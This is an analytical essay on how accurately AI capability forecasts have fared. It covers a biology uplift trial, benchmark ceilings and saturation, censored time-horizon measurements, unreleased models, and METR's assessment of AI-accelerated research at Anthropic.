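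Poor use of the tools explains part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with either several AI models, again including o3, or only the internet. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for experts without AI. On another test, about organisms that cause human disease, AI raised novices' scores from 10.4% to 41.3%, while experts scored 31%.

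Across all eight sets, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a rise of about 3.4-fold. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Ten people with no scientific background answered most of the written-test questions, and some participants in the study had tested AI models before.

The novices still did worse than AI on its own in many of the tests. On the virology test, they scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while o3 alone had earlier scored 43.8%. The novices therefore got about 58% of the possible gain ((27.7 − 5.1) / (43.8 − 5.1)), though this comparison is rough because the novices' and o3's scores come from different studies. Even without using the AI as well as they could have, the novices beat experts on written tests, so most of the gap must come from the difference between answering questions and doing laboratory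 work.

Active Site's participants had a harder time using AI because they had to come up with their own questions. On the virology test, an expert wrote each question in technical terms and included the relevant details. A novice whose cells are dying has to notice the problem, work out which details matter and recognise a bad answer. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded an image to the AI. Yet people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. That doesn't rule out a benefit from better use, since people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

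Tacit skill is the usual explanation for why laboratory work is hard to learn from text, but the trial's evidence for it is mixed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which suggests that people learn things from watching a procedure that they can't learn from a written answer. But AI helped most with growing cells, which depends on clean technique and a trained eye, and not at all with assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty lay in choosing the right pieces and materials. If tacit skill were the main obstacle, AI should have helped least with growing cells.

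Hong and colleagues had expected the reverse. When they planned the trial, they assumed AI would raise success from 58.5% to 85.5% in assembling DNA, but only from 53% to 58% in growing cells. Their mistake suggests that it is hard to predict which parts of a job AI will help with, even for people who know both the job and the models well.

Time may matter more than either of these explanations implies. AI finds and summarises information very quickly, which is a large advantage over someone who has a few hours to answer a question. Over eight weeks, people with only a search engine can find much of the same information. The AI group's earlier success at growing cells fits this idea. So does a long task from Zhang and colleagues, in which novices designed a virology experiment and were all given the key research paper. They scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. This is weak evidence,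 because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

The written test therefore measures only part of what makes a model dangerous. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a more recent model, likewise treats the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. A forecast can be both far too slow about that knowledge and too fast about what a novice does with it.

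Some of the forecasters' error in the two trials may have nothing to do with AI. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters, on average, overestimate treatment effects in social science experiments. People who hear about a large trial may assume that there is an effect to find. The forecasters in both trials were also estimating what existing tools would do for people, so their errors are weak evidence about whether they overestimate how quickly AI itself will improve.

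### What forecasters expect from a repeat

The trial's result only slightly changed forecasters' views of the danger. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is sensible because the trial could not rule out a doubling of the success rate, and it also reflects the many other things an outbreak depends on.

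The starting figure of 0.3% is more puzzling. Experts in the earlier study had said the risk would be 1.5% once AI matched the top team of virologists, which it had done by the time of this survey. The two surveys had different respondents and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, forecasters seem to have given the milestone less weight after AI reached it than the experts did when it was hypothetical. This is a reason for planners to be wary of predictions of how much a future test result would change someone's mind.

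Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to predict the results of repeating the trial with newer models. The median forecast for the AI group was a 7% success rate in 2026 and 11% in 2030. For 2026, the middle half of the forecasts ranged only from 6% to 7.5%. The forecasters had just learned that their earlier predictions were too high, and they moved their new ones close to the trial's result. Assembling DNA held back most participants, so the success rate could rise much faster than forecast if newer models give correct instructions for that step.

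Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with models from 2026, so these forecasts remain unresolved. A repeat with 77 people in the AI group would not test them well, because at a true rate of 7%, five or six people would finish on average, and chance would often produce as few as three or as many as eight. A more informative trial would need several times as many participants, or would use progress through the steps as its main result.

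## How benchmark ceilings distort the record

Much of the evidence that forecasts were too slow or too fast comes from benchmark scores, which cannot rise above a maximum. Even if models improve at a steady pace, their scores will rise faster in the middle of the scale and slower near the top. The ceiling can therefore make a sound forecast look wrong or hide a real error.

### The S-curve and the log-odds scale

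*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, uses a simple formula for the score p of a model with capability C on a benchmark of difficulty D:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is an S-curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and α sets how steeply the score rises around that point. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average, so it is a good but imperfect approximation.

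Rearranged, the formula becomes ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(C − D). The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is zero at 50% and has no upper or lower limit. Going from 50% to 73% adds one unit, and so does going from 73% to 88% or from 88% to 95%. If the S-curve is right, these are equal gains in capability, although they add 23, 15 and 7 percentage points.

The pace ratio on this scale is the actual gain in log-odds divided by the forecast gain. We don't need to know the benchmark's difficulty, D, or its steepness, α, because D cancels when we subtract the starting value and α cancels when we divide. Here are two of the one-year forecasts from AI Digest's 2025 survey, with log-odds in brackets.

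| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Outcome | Ratio in points | Ratio in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% (−0.62) | 62% (0.49) | 82% (1.52) | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, with o3 | 71.7% (0.93) | 88% (1.99) | 80.9% (1.44) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, without o3 | 55% (0.20) | 88% (1.99) | 80.9% (1.44) | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Both errors grow when measured in log-odds, because the points between forecast and outcome lie high on the curve, where each point takes more capability. The SWE-bench error also grows relative to the Cybench error, which is almost three times as large in percentage points (20 against 7.1) but less than twice as large in log-odds (1.03 against 0.55).

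The log-odds scale also has weaknesses. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on measuring AI progress, raises one using the chance of outscoring another person on a mathematics test. The log-odds formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% as equal to a rise from 73% to 88%, but the two need not be equal gains in mathematical ability. The same applies to benchmark scores. The scale also magnifies luck near the top. On Cybench's 40 exercises, a 21st success adds 0.10 units, a 39th adds 0.72, and a 40th makes the score infinite. It is safest to rely on conclusions that hold on both scales, as the direction of these two errors does.

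### When faulty questions lower the ceiling

Some benchmarks contain questions that no model can get right, because the problem statement is wrong or the marking rejects correct answers. If these questions limit the score to c, the log-odds for a score p become ln(p / (c − p)).

Suppose the ceiling c is 90% for SWE-bench Verified. The median forecast of 88% is then just below the maximum, and the pace ratio from the o3 score falls from 0.5 to 0.3. This makes the forecast look even more excessive, perhaps unfairly. A respondent who thought the maximum was 100% and forecast a rise from 55% to 88% was expecting a gain of 1.79 units. With a 90% ceiling, that gain would have produced a score of 81%, almost exactly the outcome. Such a respondent would have been right about AI progress but mistaken about the test's maximum score. However, Epoch AI found that some respondents had assumed the benchmark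 would saturate at around 90%, so this explanation doesn't apply to them.

The exact ceiling is uncertain. OpenAI's later audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), found more faulty problems than Epoch AI's estimate of 5% to 10%. Engineers examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and judged that flaws made 59.4% of them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, which would put the ceiling near 84%, below the median forecast.

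Yet Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%, according to a commenter on *Claude Mythos system card preview* who had been unsure such a score was possible. Models can exceed the ceiling by recalling answers they have seen before. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 of the nearly impossible problems. In one case the tests required a parameter that the problem never clearly asked for, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. It is unclear how much recall contributed to Mythos Preview's score. Because faulty questions lower scores and leaked answers raise them, the SWE-bench forecast is weak evidence that respondents overestimated how capable AI would be.

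Estimating the ceiling is sometimes easier. For its cyber index, Epoch AI set the ceiling at 95% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known software flaws, because about 5% of the descriptions were too vague. It set the ceiling at 65% on ExploitGym, where a model must use a flaw to run its own code, because the benchmark's makers thought only 60% to 70% of the flaws allowed this. Any ExploitGym ceiling of 50% or more gave nearly the same index.

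### Why large errors near the top are mostly too fast

The best score on record cannot fall, and it cannot rise above the benchmark's maximum score, c. If the record starts at s and the forecast is f, the forecast can be too fast by at most f − s points and too slow by at most c − f points. The pace ratio, which is the actual gain in points divided by the forecast gain, can be at most (c − s) / (f − s).

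A benchmark's maximum score limits how many times larger the actual gain can be than the forecast gain. For the Hypermind forecast that the best MATH score would rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, that limit was 16. For the SWE-bench forecast, measured from o3's score, it was 1.7, or 1.1 if the highest achievable score was 90%. With a limit of 1.1, the forecast would have looked nearly perfect even if AI had become a flawless programmer.

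The next table shows the effect at three starting scores. In each row, a forecaster expects a gain of one unit of log-odds, and the actual gain is zero, two or four units.

| Start | Forecast | No gain | Gain of two units | Gain of four units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 points too fast | 15.5 points too slow | 62 points too slow |
| 50% | 73% | 23 points too fast | 15 points too slow | 25 points too slow |
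| 90% | 96% | 6 points too fast | 2.5 points too slow | 4 points too slow |

When a benchmark score starts at 5%, a forecaster who underestimates progress fourfold makes a very large error. When the score starts at 90%, only 10 points remain, and the same mistake produces a smaller error than predicting progress that never comes. Large errors near the ceiling therefore come mostly from forecasts that were too fast, whatever the forecaster's general outlook.

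Throughout the record, forecasts tend to be too slow when a benchmark's starting score is low and too fast when it is high. The most dramatic underestimates were on MATH, which started at 6.9%, and FrontierMath, which started at 19% for LEAP's experts. Of the 2025 survey's five median forecasts, only the one for SWE-bench Verified, which had the highest starting score, was too fast. The ceiling does not explain every forecast that was too fast, however. Two of the three AI Futures Project staff members made their worst errors by overestimating progress on RE-Bench, where scores had plenty of room to rise.

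Forecasts made low on the curve can also be too slow because nobody can see how steep the rise will be while every model scores close to zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have done well on them. A forecaster looking at the same scores would also overestimate the difficulty and expect the benchmark to last longer than it does.

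The highest possible average score across RE-Bench's seven problems was 1.82, so the forecasts above that could only turn out too fast. Epoch AI suspects that the respondents who made them had not considered the limit. However, the outcome covered only five of the problems, which changed the limit. The estimated maximum scores for individual problems range from 1.25 to 2.53, so the highest possible average for five problems was between 1.54 and 2.03, depending on which two were missing.

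### Measurements that stop at a limit

Statisticians call a measurement censored when it shows only that a value lies beyond some limit. Time horizons can be censored too, because researchers can't estimate them without tasks that models fail.

AISI was close to this point in spring 2026. Its longest hacking task takes an expert 12 hours, and the newest models solved nearly all of the six tasks that take eight hours or more. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per task, and says that horizons become "impossible to calculate" without this limit. GPT-5.5 sometimes failed one of the six longest tasks under the limit but solved it every time without it.

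In an invented example, the horizon starts at one hour, and three people forecast that it will reach 4, 10 and 24 hours. The test then shows only that it is above 12 hours. The 4-hour and 10-hour forecasts were too slow, but we cannot tell by how much. Measured in doublings, the pace ratio for the 4-hour forecast is at least 1.8 (log₂ 12 / log₂ 4). The 24-hour forecast could be too slow or too fast. If the organisers leave it out, the record contains only forecasts that were too slow. If they enter 12 hours as the outcome, the 24-hour forecast counts as too fast even if the true horizon is 50 hours.

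The token limit adds a bias in the other direction. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its simulated company networks, expects that more would improve results further, and finds that recent models gain the most from a larger allowance. The limit therefore lowers measured capability and hides some of its growth. If a forecast of what models can do without the limit is judged against AISI's restricted horizon, it will look faster relative to actual progress than it was. A forecast that is too slow even on the restricted measure was clearly too slow, but one that looks too fast on that measure may not have been.

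METR had run into the same difficulty earlier. In December 2025 it estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, METR said it did not think the upper figure reflected the model's real ability and blamed a shortage of long tasks. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), it called even its expanded set of tasks "nearly saturated". Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 exceeds the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably with that set, so settling the forecast properly requires new tasks.

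The choice of curve matters more when tasks are scarce. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that its usual curve is very sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. At the recent pace, horizons double about every four months, so switching curves could make an accurate forecast of the 80% horizon about four months too slow, even with no new test results.

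Longer tasks are hard to produce. In replies to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critique of these measurements, METR staff said that timing human experts on two existing task sets had taken several researcher-years and was still incomplete. METR and Epoch AI had also built MirrorCode, a set of much longer programming tasks, but models seem to have partly saturated it while it was still in development.

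### How benchmarks enter and leave the record

Designers want a benchmark that current models mostly fail, since an easy one would soon be useless. They may therefore select questions that those models get wrong, which can make the starting score too low. Suppose designers collect 1,000 questions. The best model can never solve 500 of them and solves each of the others half the time. The designers let it try every question once and keep the 750 it gets wrong. Its starting score on the new benchmark is zero by construction, but on a second attempt it would solve about 125 questions, or 17%. Anyone who measured progress from zero would count those 17 points as an improvement, although the model had not changed.

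Forecasting surveys favour new benchmarks because scores on old ones have little room to rise. Most of their questions are therefore about benchmarks where scores are still low, and there forecasts can be far too slow. A survey of nearly saturated benchmarks would probably find smaller errors and more forecasts that were too fast, even with the same forecasters.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises the possibility that the way researchers choose tests explains why both Epoch AI's general index and METR's time horizons seemed to speed up in 2024. The two series would then share a flaw, so their agreement would not confirm the speed-up. But test selection would not explain why AI systems breached the UK's hardest simulated network so much sooner than its designers expected.

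*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic study of how benchmarks age, examined 60 text-based benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score they seem able to reach. If the top models are tied but well below that level, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may separate them again. The two are easy to confuse. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score was 80.9% at the end of 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% the following February, which looked like a ceiling until Mythos Preview scored 93.9%.

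Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation by comparing the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the gap that chance could produce. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, though this difference could be due to chance. The figure for newer benchmarks matters most for short-term forecasting, because a benchmark that is useful when someone makes an 18-month forecast may no longer separate the best models when the 18 months are over.

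The count of 29 depends on a debatable choice. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions when they estimate chance variation, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. If the top model scores 81% and the fifth 75% on 500 questions, their index is 0.79 out of 1, which they class as high saturation. With the full 500 in the formula, the index is about 0.005, or very low. When they checked the effect of using the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, although the ranking changed little. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks saturate first than about how many have saturated. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions were more saturated. Hiding the test questions made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden questions.

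Hacking tests may become outdated faster. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford University's annual AI Index, which found that tests meant to last for years are "saturated in months". David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company considered public hacking benchmarks "totally saturated" by the last quarter of 2025, although the best official Cybench score at the end of that year was still 82%. Slater sells AI-based security testing, so he has a reason to emphasise what his agents can do. But those agents had extra training and human expertise behind them, and specialists with such advantages can reach a benchmark's ceiling before the official scores do.

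When developers stop reporting scores on a benchmark, forecasts of those scores can no longer be properly checked. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. If they do, the best reported score may stay the same while models improve, and any open forecast of a higher score will look too fast. Organisers can cancel such questions, as AI Digest did when OpenAI dropped its persuasion rating, but then nobody learns whether the forecasts were too slow or too fast.

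A benchmark's scores can also change meaning while its name stays the same, as happened when OSWorld's maintainers altered most of its tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, scores rose significantly in February 2026 when Epoch AI upgraded the software around the models and their token limits. A January forecast based on the earlier scores would have looked slower after the upgrade, even though the models were the same.

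### Questions that keep working

A pooled capability index avoids many of these problems by combining tests of different difficulty on one scale. As models saturate the older tests, the newer tests measure further progress. This works only if enough models have taken both for researchers to compare the tests' difficulty.

Such an index also seems easier to forecast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extended the trend in a straight line from September 2024 and slightly underestimated the following year's progress. That is a respectable result, since the researchers deliberately chose a date just before reasoning models arrived. On real data up to late 2025, the index rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

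Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked similar at first because many of the benchmarks used to compare them were nearly saturated. The gap became clear after Epoch AI included newer, harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, in its cyber index, which pools results from multiple benchmarks. Someone who had forecast scores on the older tests might have seemed accurate while missing the jump in capability.

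A single general index could, however, miss a sudden gain in one skill. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their general capability predicted, and worse on a test involving images. A question about hacking should therefore use a cyber index. The choice of tests also affects an index, since splitting one benchmark in two would double its weight. One safeguard is to settle a question on several indices. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, repeated its analysis on two other scales. Two of its three findings held on both, and the third held on only one.

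Question writers also need a rule for benchmark revisions. For Manifold's question on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the latest official score at the end of 2026 counts even if Epoch AI has changed the benchmarks. If the scores change meaning, the resolver may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. For Manifold's question on METR's doubling time, a new set of tasks counts only if it is a clear successor and equally difficult at the same task length. That condition may soon matter, because METR's November update added more open-ended tasks as well as longer ones, according to Newsroom America. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* recommends reading the horizons together with diagnostic charts, which would help a resolver judge whether the new tasks are comparable. A stricter rule would require testing several models on both versions, so that the resolver could convert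 scores from one to the other.

When a measure is censored, it helps to ask forecasters for the probability of passing fixed levels instead of a single number. AISI's tasks may not show whether a horizon is 15 hours or 50, but they could show that it has passed 2, 4 or 8 hours. A forecaster who gave a 20% chance to a level that AI reached would receive a Brier score of 0.64, whatever the exact horizon was.

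Other measures can still show progress after models start to succeed every time. Slater told Axios that hacking tests should measure how much effort or money an attack takes. AISI's results on its Zero Energy network already allow a cost comparison, and the newer Astra model's typical run cost about 60% less than its predecessor's. At the bottom of the scale, partial credit can show progress before models start to succeed. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research, calculates its index using the margin by which each attempt beats or misses a human solution, so a near miss counts for more than an attempt that falls far short.

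Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark designers to use more questions, refresh them regularly and decide in advance when to retire the test. Forecasting organisers could also name a successor benchmark and set a rule for converting scores before anyone submits a forecast. They could state the estimated ceiling beside the starting score and reject impossible answers. Rejecting those answers would have caught the RE-Bench forecasts above 1.82.

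## Unreleased models and what forecasters cannot see

AI companies use their newest models for weeks or months before outsiders can test them, so the best published score is often below what existing models can do. This usually makes public forecasts too slow, but it can make them too fast, depending on how old the starting figure is, how long companies hold models back and which results they publish.

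### Out-of-date starting points

A forecaster who predicts the right amount of growth but starts from an outdated score will still be too slow. About a third of the respondents to the 2025 survey had already answered when OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. OpenAI presumably knew roughly how good o3 was while some of those people were forecasting from 2%.

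The same survey gave respondents an outdated figure for AI companies' combined revenue. Epoch AI points out that the figure, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and that the true total by December was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the figure respondents saw. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion, still short of the actual $30.4 billion. The outdated figure therefore explains at most about 40% of the error, and less if some respondents knew the newer one. The rest came from expecting too little growth.

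Ajeya Cotra's January forecast that the time horizon would rise about fivefold in 2026, to 24 hours, was out of date within weeks. She started from Claude Opus 4.5, but she notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that Claude Opus 4.6 followed only two and a half months after it, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Anthropic was almost certainly testing the new model when she made her forecast. If she had known its horizon and still expected a fivefold rise, she would have predicted about 60 hours. She might instead have treated the model as some of the year's growth arriving early, so 60 hours is a rough upper limit on what she would have predicted with that information.

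### How the wording decides the verdict

Suppose a company's models improve steadily and reach the public three months after its staff start using them. On 1 January a forecaster looks at the best public model and predicts 12 months' worth of further progress by the end of December. At the end of December the best public model matches the forecast, but the best internal model is three months further on, or 15 months ahead of the forecaster's starting point. The pace ratio is 1.0 if the question is about released models and 1.25 if it is about all models.

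Unreleased models distort the shortest forecasts most. With a lead time of L months and a gap of g months, the ratio for existing models is (L + g) / L. A three-month gap therefore gives a ratio of 2.0 for a forecast three months ahead, but only 1.125 for a forecast two years ahead.

Forecasts about released models look too fast if the gap grows, but a steady gap causes no problem. If the company in the example starts holding models back for six months instead of three, the public sees only nine months of progress during the year. The ratio falls to 0.75, even though AI improved exactly as the forecaster expected.

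Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks one could argue from public models alone that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise grew at the old rate. But growth has clearly sped up if Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A forecast that the old rate would continue after that jump could therefore be about right for public models and too slow for internal ones.

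The better wording depends on the danger. A planner worried about criminals who pay to use a public model needs a forecast of what companies will release. Internal models matter more for automated AI research, because a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor.

### How long have the gaps been?

OpenAI announced o3's scores in December 2024 but didn't release the model until April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview went only to selected partners in April 2026. Judging by Epoch AI's cyber index, someone who could see only GPT-5.5, from the same month, would have thought the frontier of AI hacking skill was about four months behind where it was.

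Even people who could test Mythos Preview did not all test the same version. AISI tested one version and later received a stronger one, which was the first model to complete a simulated company network. AISI concluded that estimates of the frontier can rise even when a company releases no new model. METR's time horizon of 8 May, which forecasters on the LEAP panel could have used, came from the weaker version, although partners had received the stronger one at least a week earlier.

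On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about six weeks later. If Astra is at least as good at mathematics as the unreleased model, the public waited about six weeks for that level of skill, plus the time that model spent on the papers. If Astra is worse, the wait is longer. Someone forecasting in September what AI could prove by the end of the year could not have tested the unreleased model, which was the most relevant one.

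These gaps are short compared with many of the errors in the record. At a doubling time of four months, the time horizon grows by about 30% during a six-week gap and doubles during a four-month gap. A four-month gap raises the pace ratio of a one-year forecast to 1.33. That would explain much of the error on some benchmarks, but it is far below the ratio of 7.5 on the MATH benchmark in 2022. Most of the large underestimates must have had other causes.

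Google DeepMind's recent progress also suggests that better internal models may not keep a company ahead for long. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) describes having dismissed DeepMind as a serious competitor because OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to have stronger models to help with their research. By November, DeepMind's public models were competitive again. Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind's internal models are probably still behind, so its recovery is better evidence about the gap between companies' public models than about the gap between their internal ones.

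Even after a model is released, the company may get results from it that customers cannot reproduce. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users can. His figure is informal, but AISI's tests also found that recent models do better when they can process more text, which takes more computing power.

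### Choosing which results to publish

Companies can skew forecasts in either direction by choosing what to report. If they publish their most flattering scores, forecasters start with too high an estimate of current capabilities, and their later forecasts look too fast. For example, OpenAI's own FrontierMath score for o3 was about five points higher than the best score Epoch AI measured. If companies hide signs of dangerous capabilities, forecasters start with too low an estimate.

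Forecasters can also make mistakes by expecting companies to withhold results that they end up disclosing, as many respondents to the 2025 survey did with Cybench. Some of them may have correctly predicted how good AI would be at hacking and missed only because they underestimated how much companies would disclose.

A company's own summary can be less informative than the evidence behind it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

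A forecast that Anthropic would report a doubling by August would have resolved "no", although the doubling may have happened by then. METR thought the difference mattered. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That judgment became public on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July.

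In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion about automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report if it had seen only the evidence in that report. METR also found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR published its main assessment of Anthropic on the same day as the November review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves and were not given access.

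Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The published evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the best score on that index had been rising by about 15 points a year and then rose by about 29 a year, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

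The interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the benchmark questions are, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration was not real. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes the newest scores less certain.

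*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists another weakness of Anthropic's index: few models and tests appear in both the internal and the public data. Only that small overlap links the two scales, so an error in the link would shift the internal models up or down together. This could create or hide a bend in the trend where the unreleased models enter the chart.

METR had stronger evidence than the index, but readers cannot see it. METR says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said that confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR could name the kinds of evidence it had seen, which included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and of Anthropic's own forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work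 harder to check.

The redactions matter most in judging what caused the speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but Anthropic redacted the supporting evidence. METR's guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

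METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. These are sensible precautions, but a forecaster who relies on the headline figure of a twofold acceleration is trusting METR's judgment more than its published data, which alone would support a range from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

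### The AI 2027 authors change their forecasts

Five days later, the AI Futures Project moved its dates sharply earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from METR's doubling and 80% guess that AI itself was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives nearly the same figure (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The same calculation with METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives 1.2 to 2.4.

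A speed-up of 1.7 would put AI research about five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in February the group had graded AI's effect on research as the measure furthest behind the scenario. It would also mean that the group's August forecast was much too slow. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

The revised forecast is for a "superhuman AI researcher", which roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of this before 2029 at 50%. In November, all the contributors expected it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. Their estimates of the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

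They reached these dates by several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their existing model, keeping only simulated paths with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on the automation of its research tasks | Late 2027 |
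| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The closeness of the dates is only weakly reassuring because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures, and an error in either would shift several dates at once. The earliest date calls for particular caution because fewer than one in 25 of the paths in Kokotajlo's August distribution passed the filter. An outcome that unlikely under the model may mean the model itself is wrong, and filtering its paths cannot fix that. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions. They had also published quickly and warned that their calculations might contain errors.

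### Objections to the revision

The dispute depends on how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the investigation, explains the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. With experiment compute on its old trend, labour would have to be 2.5² ≈ 6 times as effective. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

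Her figure is close to the average of 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in October. But staff answered informal polls by adding emoji to messages, and METR treats the results as very loose evidence. Programmers in METR's earlier trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an earlier post about a staff survey, asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long people had spent answering it, or else to stop including the result in its safety reports.

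Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings but now thinks they leave out experiment compute, which researchers use to test ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI. In Cotra's simpler model, the same doubling would cut the required labour uplift from about six to about three. The objection is strong because it can hold even if METR's overall figure is right.

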